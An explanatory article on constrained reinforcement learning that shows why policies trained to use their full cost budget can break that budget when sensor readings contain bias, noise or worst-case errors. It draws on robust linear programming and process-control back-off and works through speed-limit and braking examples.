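# Why Cost-Constrained Policies Near Their Budget Are Fragile to Observation Errors

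## Constrained policies, cost budgets and observation errors

Constrained (or safe) reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm under a set limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program receives a number called the reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A robot that learns to run this way will run as fast as it can, even if it knocks things over. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, for events that should stay rare. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* describes constrained reinforcement learning as ordinary reinforcement learning plus cost functions that the agent has to keep within bounds.

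Researchers usually train such programs in simulation, where the program receives the exact state of its surroundings, but readings from real sensors contain errors. These errors matter under a cost limit because the best behaviour generally uses the whole allowance, as Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove for finite problems in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Using the whole allowance often means operating close to the conditions that incur cost, where a small error in a reading may be enough to push the program over the limit.

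### The constrained problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state s (for a car, its position, speed and heading). A policy π assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. The policy draws an action a, such as a throttle setting, from the distribution for s, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Each step yields a reward r and a cost c, which is very often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other.

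Two totals describe how a policy performs:

V_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

V_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

E is the average over all the runs, or episodes, that the policy could produce, since the starting state, the environment and the policy's choices may all involve chance. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. The task is to find the policy with the highest V_r(π) among those with V_c(π) ≤ κ, where κ is the cost budget. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses this notation; Fan and colleagues write d for κ.

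Theory and experiment are easy to confuse here because theorems mostly concern discounted cost, while experiments tend to report the plain sum over an episode. The survey by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, also defines total cost without a discount. The two can differ substantially. With γ = 0.995, the value Liu and colleagues use, a cost of 1 at each of 200 steps adds up to 200 undiscounted and about 127 discounted.

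The budget κ limits the average cost over episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. Suppose κ = 5, with no discounting and a cost of 1 per violation. A policy that drives without a violation in 39 out of 40 episodes, but commits one at each of the 200 steps in the fortieth, has an average cost of 5 and satisfies the constraint. Liu and colleagues note that even the optimal policy may well exceed κ in a single episode. A stricter formulation requires the cost to stay under a threshold at every state the policy visits. Xu and colleagues describe it as harder to solve and less studied. They also distinguish a limit on the finished policy from one that holds throughout training. Here the budget always means the common version, a limit on the finished policy's average cost.

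Liu and colleagues give practical reasons for keeping reward and cost separate rather than subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed weight and maximising the result. Nobody can say what a given value of the combined score means, and choosing the weight takes detailed knowledge of the task. Separate totals can also be checked against whatever limit an application requires. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) add a mathematical reason in *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning generally. A weight sets how performance is traded against harm, and only indirectly determines how much harm results. In one of their small examples, no weight produces a solution at the limit, because every weight below 1 produces one that ignores the limit and every weight above 1 produces one that leaves the allowance entirely unused. In another example, a search for the weight that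 would make a neural network 50% sparse took seven training runs.

Their small example depends on the problem being non-convex, which roughly means that blends of good solutions need not be good. The idealised constrained Markov decision process avoids this difficulty because reward and cost are both linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, a fact that Fan and colleagues use. A correct weight then exists, but finding it amounts to solving the constrained problem, and even with that weight, policies above and below the budget can tie for best. When the policy is a neural network, reward and cost are no longer linear in the adjustable parameters.

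Penalties that apply only to spending above the budget have a different weakness. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training constrained policies, smooth penalties of this kind typically match the original problem only as the weight grows without bound, and large weights can make training noisy and the resulting policy too cautious. In *MC-CPO* (2026), which deals with tutoring software, the comparison method subtracts learning-related costs from a reward for student engagement. Where engagement outweighs the penalty, the strategy with the best combined score may still favor engagement at the expense of learning, and in the larger experiments, changing the weight from 0.05 to 5 made no difference. These problems count against weighted sums when the limit is a requirement, though not, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, when it is only a preference.

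### Errors in what the policy observes

So far the policy has received the true state s. Suppose instead that it receives a reading ν(s), which may differ from s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) set out the usual model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The policy draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment moves from the true state according to P(s′ | s, a), and the cost also depends on the true state. In their example, a car navigating by GPS takes a route that would be safe from its displayed position, but hits a wall because it is somewhere else.

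The symbol π∘ν denotes the policy acting on faulty readings, so V_c(π∘ν) is the expected cost under the error. The physical world is unchanged, so the car has the same mass and brakes, and its steering still does what the policy commands. Xu and colleagues treat changed physics and unreliable actuators as separate problems with their own mathematics. In the basic case, the policy has trained only on correct readings, and the errors begin after training.

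Much depends on what the error looks like from one step to the next.

Random noise has no preferred direction. For example, the position on a phone's map can jitter by a few metres in any direction while the phone's owner stands still. Liu and colleagues model noise by drawing each reading uniformly from a small region around the true state.

A constant bias adds the same error b to the observation at every step, so ν(s) = s + b. A bathroom scale that always reads one kilogram too low has such a bias, and repeated weighing does not correct it.

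A worst-case error is the most harmful error within a given size limit. Suppose a grocer can tip the shop scale by up to 20 grams unnoticed, and at each sale tips it in whichever direction costs the customer most. The 20 grams correspond to a radius ε. Formally, the reading for a true state s may be any s′ with ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε, and the worst-case error is the choice of readings that makes V_c(π∘ν) as large as possible. The experiments of Liu and colleagues measure the size of an error by its largest component, so every sensor value can be wrong by ε at once. *TCRL* (2026), a training method for errors that are linked across time steps, still uses the radius ε but limits worst-case cost instead of expected cost.

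Worst-case errors are worth studying even where nobody is tampering with the sensors, because a policy that stays within its budget under the worst-case error of size ε also stays within it under any noise or bias no larger than ε. This follows from a proof by Liu and colleagues that, for any policy, some fixed rule for distorting readings does at least as much harm as every randomised rule under the same limit on error size. Good results under random noise, however, are weak evidence about the worst case. A worst-case figure also doesn't measure how often such an error would arise by chance, which could be almost never in a system with many sensors.

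For a constrained policy, the worst observation error is the one that raises the cost most. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the error that lowers the reward most, which is the natural target in ordinary reinforcement learning. These can be different errors. For example, if an error makes a car stop, the car earns no reward but doesn't break the speed limit.

### Budget slack, hazard distance and fragility

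Two quantities both answer to the phrase "safety margin", and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from treating them as one.

Budget slack, κ − V_c(π), is the part of the budget that the policy leaves unused when its observations are correct. Fan and colleagues use the negative of this quantity, which they call the constraint residual. They observe that we can infer little about a policy's slack from the fact that it satisfies V_c(π) ≤ κ, because policies with ample slack and policies with none both satisfy it.

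Some physical states incur cost and others do not, and the hazard boundary is the edge between them. A policy's hazard distance is how far the states it visits lie from that boundary. Since a policy visits many states, this is a spread of distances, which one can summarise by the typical distance or by the share of steps that fall very close to the boundary. Slack is measured in units of cost, whereas hazard distance is measured in the units of the state, such as metres or kilometres per hour, which are also the units of a sensor error. The literature uses the word "boundary" loosely. When Fan and colleagues write that an optimal policy lies on the boundary, they mean that its cost equals d exactly, which describes its slack and not its hazard distance.

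In one of the tasks Liu and colleagues use to test their policies, a simulated car earns reward for covering distance and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends above a speed limit or outside the track. The cost limit is 5, and each episode lasts 200 steps. For illustration, we can set the speed limit at 100 km/h and compare two ways of driving, first with a correct speedometer and then with one that reads 2 km/h too low. Each car keeps its speedometer reading at its target speed.

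| | Steady car | Sprinting car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with correct readings | 99 km/h throughout | 80 km/h for 195 steps, 120 km/h for 5 |
| Cost with correct readings | 0 | 5 |
| Budget slack | 5 | 0 |
| Hazard distance on most steps | 1 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Cost with the low speedometer | 200 | 5 |
| Rise in cost | 200 | 0 |

Without the fault, the steady car uses none of its budget. With it, the car far exceeds the budget, because its true speed is 101 km/h at every step. The sprinting car has no slack, yet the same fault adds nothing to its cost. Neither car earns the highest reward possible within the budget, which comes from holding exactly 100 km/h for 195 steps and going flat out for 5. That policy has zero slack and almost no hazard distance. How generally these two properties occur together depends on the task as well as the budget.

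Fragility, the last row of the table, is the rise in expected cost that an observation error of a given size and kind causes, V_c(π∘ν) − V_c(π). Liu and colleagues define the effectiveness of an attack as the same difference. A fragility figure is meaningful only alongside the error that produced it, and it can be negative, since a speedometer that reads too high slows the car down. A policy that meets its budget under correct readings breaks it under an error exactly when its fragility exceeds its slack. Slack can therefore absorb a small rise in cost, but it does not directly affect how large the rise will be.

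Total cost alone can make a fragile policy look safe, because it depends on both how often violations occur and how long the episode lasts. A robot that violates its limit at half of 200 steps has a cost of 100, while one that violates it at every step and falls over after 20 has a cost of only 20. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) counts cost on the movements the robot physically executes and reports the rate of violations per step beside the total.

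The claim that policies near their budget are fragile depends on several steps, any of which could fail. Why does training for reward use up the budget, and when does a spent budget put the policy near a hazard? How does a wrong reading lead to cost, and how much cost did experimenters find when they gave trained policies wrong readings? The training method may also matter, since Lagrangian methods penalize cost with an adjustable weight, while projection-based methods correct each update to respect the limit. Does a smaller budget leave a policy more or less exposed to error? If a policy needs a margin, how much reward must it give up to keep one?

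## Why the best constrained policy uses its whole budget, and when that puts it near a hazard

A policy that leaves part of its cost budget unused can be improved if a riskier policy would earn more reward. Two proofs show this by mixing a cautious policy with a riskier one until the average cost reaches the limit. The proofs concern only total cost, so it takes a further argument, which holds only in some tasks, to show that a policy that uses its whole budget also ends up near a hazard.

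### Tempting policies

Liu and colleagues call a policy feasible if its expected cost is at most κ, and optimal if it is feasible and no other feasible policy earns more. A policy is tempting if it earns more than the optimal policy. In the driving task, a policy that ignores the speed limit for the whole episode is tempting because it covers more distance than any policy that keeps to the budget.

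Every tempting policy exceeds the budget, because by definition it earns more reward than the best policy within the budget. This is Lemma 1 of Liu and colleagues.

Whether there are any tempting policies depends on the task and the budget κ. If the car's top speed is 90 km/h and the limit is 100, the most rewarding behaviour is already safe, and ordinary reinforcement learning will find it without a cost signal. A large enough κ also rules out tempting policies, because it makes every policy feasible. Liu and colleagues say that a budget above the largest single-step cost is enough, but κ limits the total cost, so it has to reach the largest possible total. With 200 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, that total is 200.

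### Blending two policies

Suppose a cautious policy has an expected cost of 2 and a reward of 100, a tempting policy has a cost of 20 and a reward of 160, and κ = 5. The cautious policy leaves 3 units of budget unused. Now toss a weighted coin before each episode, and follow the tempting policy with probability 1/6 and the cautious one otherwise. The averages are:

Cost: 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 20 = 5

Reward: 5/6 × 100 + 1/6 × 160 = 110

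The blend meets the budget exactly and earns 10 more than the cautious policy, which therefore cannot have been optimal.

The same calculation works for any numbers. Let π be a feasible policy with some slack and π′ a tempting policy. The probability of following π′ should be

α = (κ − V_c(π)) / (V_c(π′) − V_c(π)),

which is the slack of π divided by the extra cost of π′, here 3/18. Since π′ exceeds the budget, α lies between 0 and 1, and the blend costs exactly κ. It earns more than π because a tempting policy earns more than any feasible one. So no policy with slack can be optimal, which is Lemma 2 of Liu and colleagues.

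The blend earns 110, but a policy with better-chosen violations might earn 120 at the same cost, so 110 is only a lower bound on the best reward. Few engineers would want to deploy the blend, because in one episode out of six it follows a policy whose expected cost is four times the budget. A limit on average cost permits this.

An ordinary policy chooses its action from the current state alone, so its choice cannot depend on how the coin fell. Liu and colleagues therefore enlarge the class of policies by adding an indicator, 0 or 1, that takes a random value at the start of the episode and keeps it throughout. The policy then chooses its action from both the state and the indicator. Lemma 2 holds for this enlarged class.

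They add that the enlargement is often unnecessary. They argue that in most environments the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a connected set, so some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly κ. This argument is correct but incomplete, because a policy at the limit could still earn less than the best policy below it.

### A proof for policies without memory

Fan and colleagues close this gap for problems with finitely many states and actions. They blend the time that policies spend in each situation. For a state s and an action a, the occupancy measure

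ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over all steps t,

is the share of its time that policy π spends in s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. The shares add up to 1. Total reward and total cost are then simple weighted sums:

V_r(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a)

V_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a)

The proof depends on the fact that any weighted average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some ordinary policy. In each state, that policy chooses each action with probability equal to the averaged time spent on that action there divided by the averaged time spent in the state. For example, suppose the cautious policy spends 12% of its time at a certain junction, where it brakes, and the tempting policy spends 3% of its time there and accelerates. With a weight of 1/6 on the tempting policy, the average contains 10% braking and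 0.5% accelerating at the junction, so the ordinary policy brakes there with probability 10/10.5, or about 95%. This policy needs no memory because it makes a new random choice at each visit. Its expected reward and cost are the same as if it picked one of the two original policies at random, with the same weights, at the start of each episode and followed it throughout.

Fan and colleagues assume that every policy with the highest possible reward, ignoring cost, exceeds the budget. This amounts to assuming that tempting policies exist. Suppose the best feasible policy left some of its budget unused. Every reward-maximising policy earns strictly more than it does, since otherwise the best feasible policy would itself maximise reward while staying within the budget. Following a reward-maximising policy for a small share of the time, and the best feasible policy for the rest, raises both reward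 and cost in proportion to that share. If the share is small enough, the mixed policy stays within the budget and earns more than the best feasible policy, which is a contradiction.

Their Theorem 4.1 therefore states that every optimal policy has a cost of exactly κ, so any policy with a lower cost is suboptimal.

### Where the result stops applying

The theorem does not directly cover real robots, whose positions and speeds are continuous. A neural network also cannot represent every possible policy. Fan and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds for a network if its best feasible policy earns as much as the best feasible policy overall. They expect this condition to hold for tables with a separate adjustable probability for every state and action, and for sufficiently expressive networks.

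The best policy may leave some of the budget unused if the class of policies is restricted. Suppose a controller has to use either the cautious policy or the tempting one and cannot randomise between them. Under a budget of 5, its best choice is the cautious policy, which leaves 3 units unused. A network that outputs a single bell-shaped distribution over throttle settings could have a milder version of this problem, because it cannot alternate between gentle and full throttle without also choosing the settings in between.

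The theorem also concerns exact optima, whereas training produces something less. The mixture argument shows how much slack a nearly optimal policy can have. Suppose 110 is the most that any feasible policy can earn, and training yields a policy that earns 109 at some cost c. Blending it with the tempting policy up to the limit gives a reward of

109 + 51 × (5 − c)/(20 − c).

This cannot exceed 110, so c is at least 4.7, and the trained policy has used nearly all of its budget. This changes if extra cost adds little reward. Suppose the tempting policy earned 101 instead of 160, and no feasible policy did better than the blend. The cautious policy would then fall short of the optimum by less than 0.2 while leaving 3 units of the budget unused, and the difference would hardly be detectable in ordinary training.

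Fan and colleagues describe the same dependence from the point of view of a policy in the middle of training. The reward gradient is the change in the network's parameters that raises reward fastest, and the cost gradient is the change that raises cost fastest. Where the two point in broadly the same direction, a small step along the cost gradient turns slack into reward at a rate of

⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²

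units of reward per unit of cost, where g_r and g_c are the two gradients. At a rate of 4, a policy with a slack of 3 could spend half of it and gain about 6. Where the gradients oppose each other, the same step lowers the reward. A half-trained car that keeps sliding off the track is an example, since learning to steer improves its reward and its cost together. A policy like that may have slack without any immediate incentive to use it.

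Trained policies often have slack, even though the optimal policy has none. Liu and colleagues trained policies with a Lagrangian method on six robot tasks, and with correct observations the average costs ranged from 0 to 4.55. On the car task with a budget of 5, the average cost was 0.16, about 3% of the budget. On a navigation task, two existing methods that Fan and colleagues compared with their own also settled at costs well below the budget.

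### What a spent budget does not determine

Liu and colleagues take Lemma 2 to suggest that the optimal policy will be vulnerable because it is "on the safety boundary". The policy has no slack, so any rise in cost breaks the budget. But how much an observation error raises the cost depends on where the policy spends its time, which V_c = κ barely constrains. In the driving task, a budget of 5 over 200 steps means an average of 2.5% of steps are unsafe. The other 97.5% could be anywhere on the safe side of the hazard boundary.

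The way violations are grouped across episodes makes no difference to average fragility. For example, two cars have the same expected cost of 5 if one speeds for 5 steps in every episode and the other speeds only in one episode in 40, for all 200 steps. If both speedometers read 2 km/h too low, both costs rise to 200 when the cars drive at 99 km/h on their lawful steps, and both stay at 5 when they drive at 80 km/h.

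The grouping does matter to anyone testing the cars. Liu and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each trained policy under each kind of error. About 28% of the time, 50 episodes with the second car would contain no violations, and the tester would conclude that the policy had a slack of 5 when it had none.

A policy that chooses between routes can also use its whole budget while staying far from the hazard on most trips. Suppose a courier robot can take a road that never comes within 50 metres of a flooded field, or a faster shortcut across the field, where each of 20 steps costs 1. With κ = 5, the best policy takes the shortcut on a quarter of its trips, which leaves zero slack. On the other trips it stays at least 50 metres from the field, so misjudging its position by a metre would not put it in the water. A larger budget would let it take the shortcut more often, but would give it no reason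 to drive closer to the field on its other trips.

Liu and colleagues use this dependence on location when they design errors for testing policies. Their Lemma 2 rewrites the total cost as a sum over the states the policy visits, weighting each state by how often the policy is there and how likely the next step is to incur cost. They point out that misleading the policy in low-risk states may have little effect. For the optimal policy, the sum equals κ whether the risk is concentrated in a few states or spread over many.

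### When a spent budget does mean a small hazard distance

In the tasks that Liu and colleagues chose, unlike the courier's, reward increases towards the hazard boundary and keeps increasing beyond it. In the Run tasks, which include the driving task, reward rises with speed. In the Circle tasks, robots earn reward for running clockwise around a target circle, but the safe region is smaller than the circle.

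Cost in the driving task also has a threshold. Up to 100 km/h, driving faster earns more reward without adding cost, so the best policy drives right at the limit on its lawful steps. This would happen under any budget that leaves the car some lawful steps. With a budget of zero, the best policy would hold exactly 100 km/h throughout.

In such a task, a policy both approaches the hazard and uses its budget because going faster earns more reward on either side of the limit. Using the budget isn't what brings it close, so a trained policy that has learned to approach the limit without crossing it can be very close to the hazard with most of its budget unused.

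Being near the budget does less harm if cost rises gradually. Suppose each step costs 0.001 for every km/h above 75. A car that holds 100 km/h then incurs 0.025 per step, or 5 over the episode, which is the whole budget. If its speedometer reads 2 km/h too low, it travels at 102 km/h and its total cost rises to 5.4. Under the threshold cost, the same error raised the cost of the best policy by 195. Many safety limits are thresholds, though, because a robot either hits a person or doesn't.

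Randomness in the car's own motion keeps its target speed further below the limit. Suppose the car aims for a single target speed, and its actual speed at each step is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on that target with standard deviation σ. The budget allows 2.5% of steps above the 100 km/h limit. Since 2.5% of a bell curve's area lies more than 1.96 standard deviations above its centre, the highest target within the budget is 100 − 1.96σ km/h.

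| Standard deviation of speed | Target speed | Cost with correct readings | Cost with speedometer 2 km/h low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 km/h | 99.8 km/h | 5 | 200 |
| 1 km/h | 98.0 km/h | 5 | 103 |
| 5 km/h | 90.2 km/h | 5 | 12 |

All three cars have zero slack and face the same error, but the rise in cost ranges from 7 to 195. Only the car with little randomness has to be close to the limit on most steps to use its budget.

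Constrained policies usually train with deliberate randomness in their actions, because they learn by trying alternatives. If someone switched that randomness off after training, the car in the middle row would hold about 98.04 km/h. With correct readings, its cost would fall from 5 to 0, so it would appear to have its full budget to spare. With the faulty speedometer, however, it would drive at 100.04 km/h on every step, for a cost of 200 instead of 103. Its typical speed would be the same as before, but the randomness would no longer keep about half of its steps under the limit.

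### The precedent in linear programming and process control

This problem arose in other fields long before reinforcement learning. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables, such as the profit from several products, subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as hours of machine time. A constraint is active if the solution meets its limit exactly. When a linear program has a best solution, it normally has one at a corner of the permitted region, where several constraints are active at once. Fan and colleagues note that a constrained Markov decision process with a known model is itself a linear program whose variables are given by the occupancy measure. Their theorem is therefore an instance of this familiar property of linear programs.

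Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, describe what happens to such solutions when the data are slightly wrong. They used standard software to solve 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems that includes many from industry. They treated coefficients as exact if they appeared in equality constraints or were simple fractions with denominators of at most 100, and treated the rest as uncertain because those numbers, such as −8.598819, looked like measurements of a machine or process. They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by 0.01% and checked whether the original solutions still met the constraints. In 13 of the 90 programs, the solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the limit.

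One program, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, one of which requires a certain sum to be at least about 23.4. The worst combination of 0.01% errors leaves the sum about 105 short, which is 450% of the required minimum. For errors this small to add up to 105, the absolute values of the terms they affect must total more than a million, so the solution depends on very large terms cancelling almost perfectly.

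Optimal solutions to linear programs usually lie on active constraints, yet most of the other 77 programs showed no violation above 50%, though smaller violations may well have occurred. An active constraint leaves no room for error, but the structure of the problem determines how much damage an error does. In this collection, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski never lost more than 1% of the objective by protecting a solution against errors of 0.1%. Their earlier paper, *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), also reports almost no loss.

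Two of their engineering examples show how optimisation removes protection that has no value in the nominal problem. In one, they looked for the most rigid framework of bars, for a given total weight, under one specified load. The calculation included no stray loads, so a bar that resisted only those would have added weight without adding rigidity. A stray load only 1% as strong as the specified one then produced 17 times the compliance, a measure of how much the framework gives way. In the other, they chose the strengths of 40 rings in an antenna to minimise its sensitivity in unwanted directions. The calculated level was 0.018, but random errors of 0.1% in the strengths raised it to at least 97 in a sample of 100 simulated antennas. A constrained policy that trains only on correct readings is in a similar position, because keeping a distance from a hazard to protect against false readings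 has no value during its training.

Linear programs are an imperfect parallel for observation errors, because the solution stays fixed while the data turn out to be different. A policy responds to what it observes, so an error changes its actions, and those actions change the states it meets next. Process control is a closer parallel, because a chemical plant also adjusts to instrument readings.

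*Selection of Controlled Variables and Robust Setpoints* (Govatsmark and Skogestad, 2005) analyses plants in which an optimiser calculates the best operating conditions and sends target values, called setpoints, to the controllers. The best setpoints often lie on active constraints, and if the controllers aim for them, an error in measurement or control can take the plant over the limit. The remedy is to move the setpoint inside the limit, which engineers call back-off. For a pressure limit of 10 bar and a measurement error of up to 0.2 bar in either direction, the setpoint has to be 9.8 bar.

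That 0.2 bar is a hazard distance, in the same units as the measurement error. Govatsmark and Skogestad also distinguish limits that must hold at every moment, such as a maximum pressure, from limits that need to hold only on average, such as product purity. For limits that must hold at every moment, the back-off has to cover the controller's own fluctuations as well as the measurement error. A limit that the plant can meet exactly, such as a fully closed valve, often needs no back-off.

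A sufficient distance therefore depends on more than the size of the instrument error. Soliman, Swartz and Baker (2008) write in *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* that a chemical plant's most profitable steady operating point generally lies where constraints intersect, and that the best back-off depends on the plant's dynamics and control system as well as on the disturbances. If the controller overshoots while correcting a false reading, 0.2 bar may not be enough.

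## How a small error in the perceived state becomes a violation

A false reading does harm only by changing the policy's actions. The harm depends on how the car or robot responds to those actions and on whether later readings let the policy correct its mistake.

### One wrong reading

When the policy acts on a wrong reading ν(s), its action probabilities π(a | ν(s)) may differ from π(a | s), the probabilities it would have used with a correct reading. A different action changes which next states are likely. It may incur a cost immediately, and even if it doesn't, it may lead to a state from which later costs are higher.

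For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. Its policy starts to brake when the displayed distance to a wall falls to 41 metres, which leaves 1 metre to spare. If the display overstates the distance by 2 metres, the car starts to brake only 39 metres from the wall and hits it at about 3 m/s. The late braking incurs no cost at the time. Perfect readings from then on would not prevent the collision, because the brakes are already fully on.

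To count both effects, let V_c(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards when all readings are correct, and let Q_c(s, a) be the same total when the policy takes action a first. Q_c(s, a) is the expected value of c + γV_c(s′), the cost now plus the discounted cost of continuing from the next state. A single wrong reading at s then changes the expected cost by

Σ [π(a | ν(s)) − π(a | s)] × Q_c(s, a), summed over all actions a.

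This sum is zero if the policy responds to both readings in the same way or if every action has the same expected cost. The second case is why a car on an empty plain can misjudge its position by 100 metres without danger. Hazard distance matters because the choice of action usually affects expected cost much more when a hazard is near.

Errors at every step need a different calculation, because each one changes the states in which the next one occurs. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use an exact formula for the difference in cost between any two policies. If the second policy is π acting on faulty readings, the formula gives its fragility:

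V_c(π∘ν) − V_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[Q_c(s, a) − V_c(s)].

The average is over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes while its readings are wrong. The policy may have rarely visited some of these states in training, and could behave poorly there even with a correct reading.

### A car held just below its speed limit

Suppose a car has a speed limit of 20 m/s and its policy holds the displayed speed at 19.8 m/s. An episode has 200 steps, each step above the limit costs 1, and the budget is 5. With a correct speedometer, the car incurs no cost.

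If the speedometer reads 0.1 m/s too low, the car travels at 19.9 m/s and incurs no cost, but if it reads 0.3 m/s too low, the car travels at 20.1 m/s and incurs a cost at every step, 200 in total. If the reading instead has a fresh random error at each step, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, and the whole error passes into the car's speed, the car exceeds the limit whenever the reading is more than 0.2 m/s too low. This happens on about a quarter of the steps.

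| Size of error | Cost if the reading is always this much too low | Cost if this is the standard deviation of a random error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 m/s | 0 | 32 |
| 0.3 m/s | 200 | 50 |
| 0.6 m/s | 200 | 74 |

The constant bias makes the cost jump because it gives every step the same true speed, so all 200 steps exceed the limit once the bias is above 0.2. A tester who tried only biases of 0.1 and 0.2 would see no sign of the jump at 0.3. Random errors spread the speeds around 19.8, so the cost rises gradually. It also stays below 100, because more than half the steps remain under the limit however large the errors are.

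Random error is sometimes more harmful than bias. This happens at 0.1 m/s, because normally distributed errors sometimes reach twice their standard deviation, while a bias of 0.1 m/s never reaches the limit.

*Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty* (2023), a study of drones, reports that noise filters handled random errors centred on zero quite well, but not an unknown bias. Its policies also tended to do better with both bias and random noise than with bias alone. A threshold cost can produce the same result in the speed example. Adding random errors of 0.3 to a bias of 0.3 lowers the cost from 200 to about 126, still 25 times the budget, because some steps fall back under the limit.

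### Errors that raise reward and errors that lower it

If the speedometer reads 0.3 m/s too high instead of too low, the car travels at 19.5 m/s, covers about 1.5% less distance, and incurs no cost. In this task, only the errors that make the car go faster endanger it.

Liu and colleagues generalize this observation in their Proposition 1. If an observation error raises the reward of the optimal policy, it must also push that policy's cost over the budget. When the error follows a fixed rule ν, π∘ν assigns a distribution over actions to every true state, so it is a policy. If it earns more reward than the optimal policy, it is a tempting policy by definition, and every tempting policy exceeds the budget.

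The proposition gives no figure for the excess, but the blending argument gives a minimum. In the earlier example, a cautious policy had a cost of 2 and a reward of 100, and the budget was 5. Assume again that no feasible policy earns more than 110. If an error raised the optimal policy's reward to 120 at a cost of only 7, following the resulting behaviour in 60% of episodes and the cautious policy in the rest would cost exactly 5 and earn 112, which is more than any feasible policy can earn. The same argument rules out any cost below 8.

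The result depends on the policy being optimal. The car that holds 19.8 m/s is suboptimal, so a reading 0.1 m/s too low raises its reward without incurring any cost. For a suboptimal policy, a violation is certain only if the error raises its reward above the optimal policy's.

Whether an error that increases reward causes a violation also depends on which policies were available when the optimum was chosen. Suppose the limit is 20 m/s in town and 30 m/s outside, the budget is zero, and the controller can only hold one displayed speed for the whole trip. Its best choice is 20 m/s. If the speedometer reads 5 m/s too low outside town, the car travels there at 25 m/s and earns more reward without breaking either limit. The error makes the car drive faster outside town than in it, which the controller could not have chosen to do.

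The converse is also false, because an error can cause violations without raising the reward above the optimum. If each step lasts one second and the car can reach 30 m/s instantly, the best policy within the budget drives at 20 m/s for 195 steps and at 30 m/s for 5, covering 4,050 metres. The car with the speedometer that reads 0.3 m/s too low covers only 4,020 metres, but its cost is 200.

Errors that lower the reward, such as one that makes a car stop, often keep the policy away from hazards. When Liu and colleagues chose errors to minimise the reward of ordinary constrained policies, the average cost was at most 1.17 on each of four tasks, where the budget was 5.

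Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain a related case in which a single score covers both the goal and safety. The score is the smaller of two numbers, one for progress towards the goal and one for the closest approach to a hazard. Suppose a robot has come no closer than 3 metres to its goal, which counts as −3, and no closer than 0.5 metres to any hazard, which counts as 0.5. Its score is −3. Reducing the clearance to 0.1 metres would not change the score, so an adversary who wants to lower it has to keep the robot from its goal. Jiang and colleagues conclude that errors chosen to lower this score cannot guarantee a violation.

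Some policies, such as those from Lagrangian methods, are trained on reward minus a multiple of cost. An adversary can lower that combined figure by raising cost, so this attack is more dangerous than one that lowers reward alone. An error can also lower reward and raise cost together, as when it makes a car hit a wall and fail to reach its destination.

### A limit on the harm from one wrong reading

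Liu and colleagues also prove upper limits on how much cost an observation error can add. These limits depend on the policy's smoothness, meaning how little its behaviour changes when the observed state changes slightly.

They measure a change in behaviour by the total variation distance, D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one reading makes a policy brake with probability 0.9 and accelerate with probability 0.1, and another reading makes these 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1. It ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for behaviour with no action in common. A policy is smooth with constant L if

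D_TV(π(· | s′), π(· | s)) ≤ L × ‖s′ − s‖,

so an error of size ε can change the action probabilities by at most Lε. Their Theorem 2 covers an error in a single reading, at state s, with correct readings afterwards:

Ṽ_c(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2Lε × (p_s C_m + γC_m/(1 − γ)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ṽ_c(s) | Expected discounted cost from s if the reading at s is wrong and all later readings are correct |
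| V_c(s) | Expected discounted cost from s if all readings are correct |
| L | Smoothness constant of the policy near s |
| ε | Largest allowed size of the observation error |
| p_s | Highest probability, over all actions, that the next state is unsafe |
| C_m | Largest possible cost of one step |
| γ | Discount factor |

The proof starts from the sum for a single wrong reading. The absolute changes in the action probabilities add up to 2D_TV, which is at most 2Lε, so the sum is at most 2Lε times the largest value of Q_c(s, a). That value is the expected cost of the next step plus the discounted cost of all later steps. The first is at most p_s C_m, since only unsafe states incur cost. The second is at most γC_m/(1 − γ), the discounted total if every later step incurred the maximum cost.

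With γ = 0.995, C_m = 1, L = 1, ε = 0.05 and p_s = 1, the limit is 0.1 × (1 + 199) = 20, so one wrong reading could add as much as 20 to the discounted cost. Liu and colleagues use these values of γ and ε for their car tasks, while L = 1 is illustrative.

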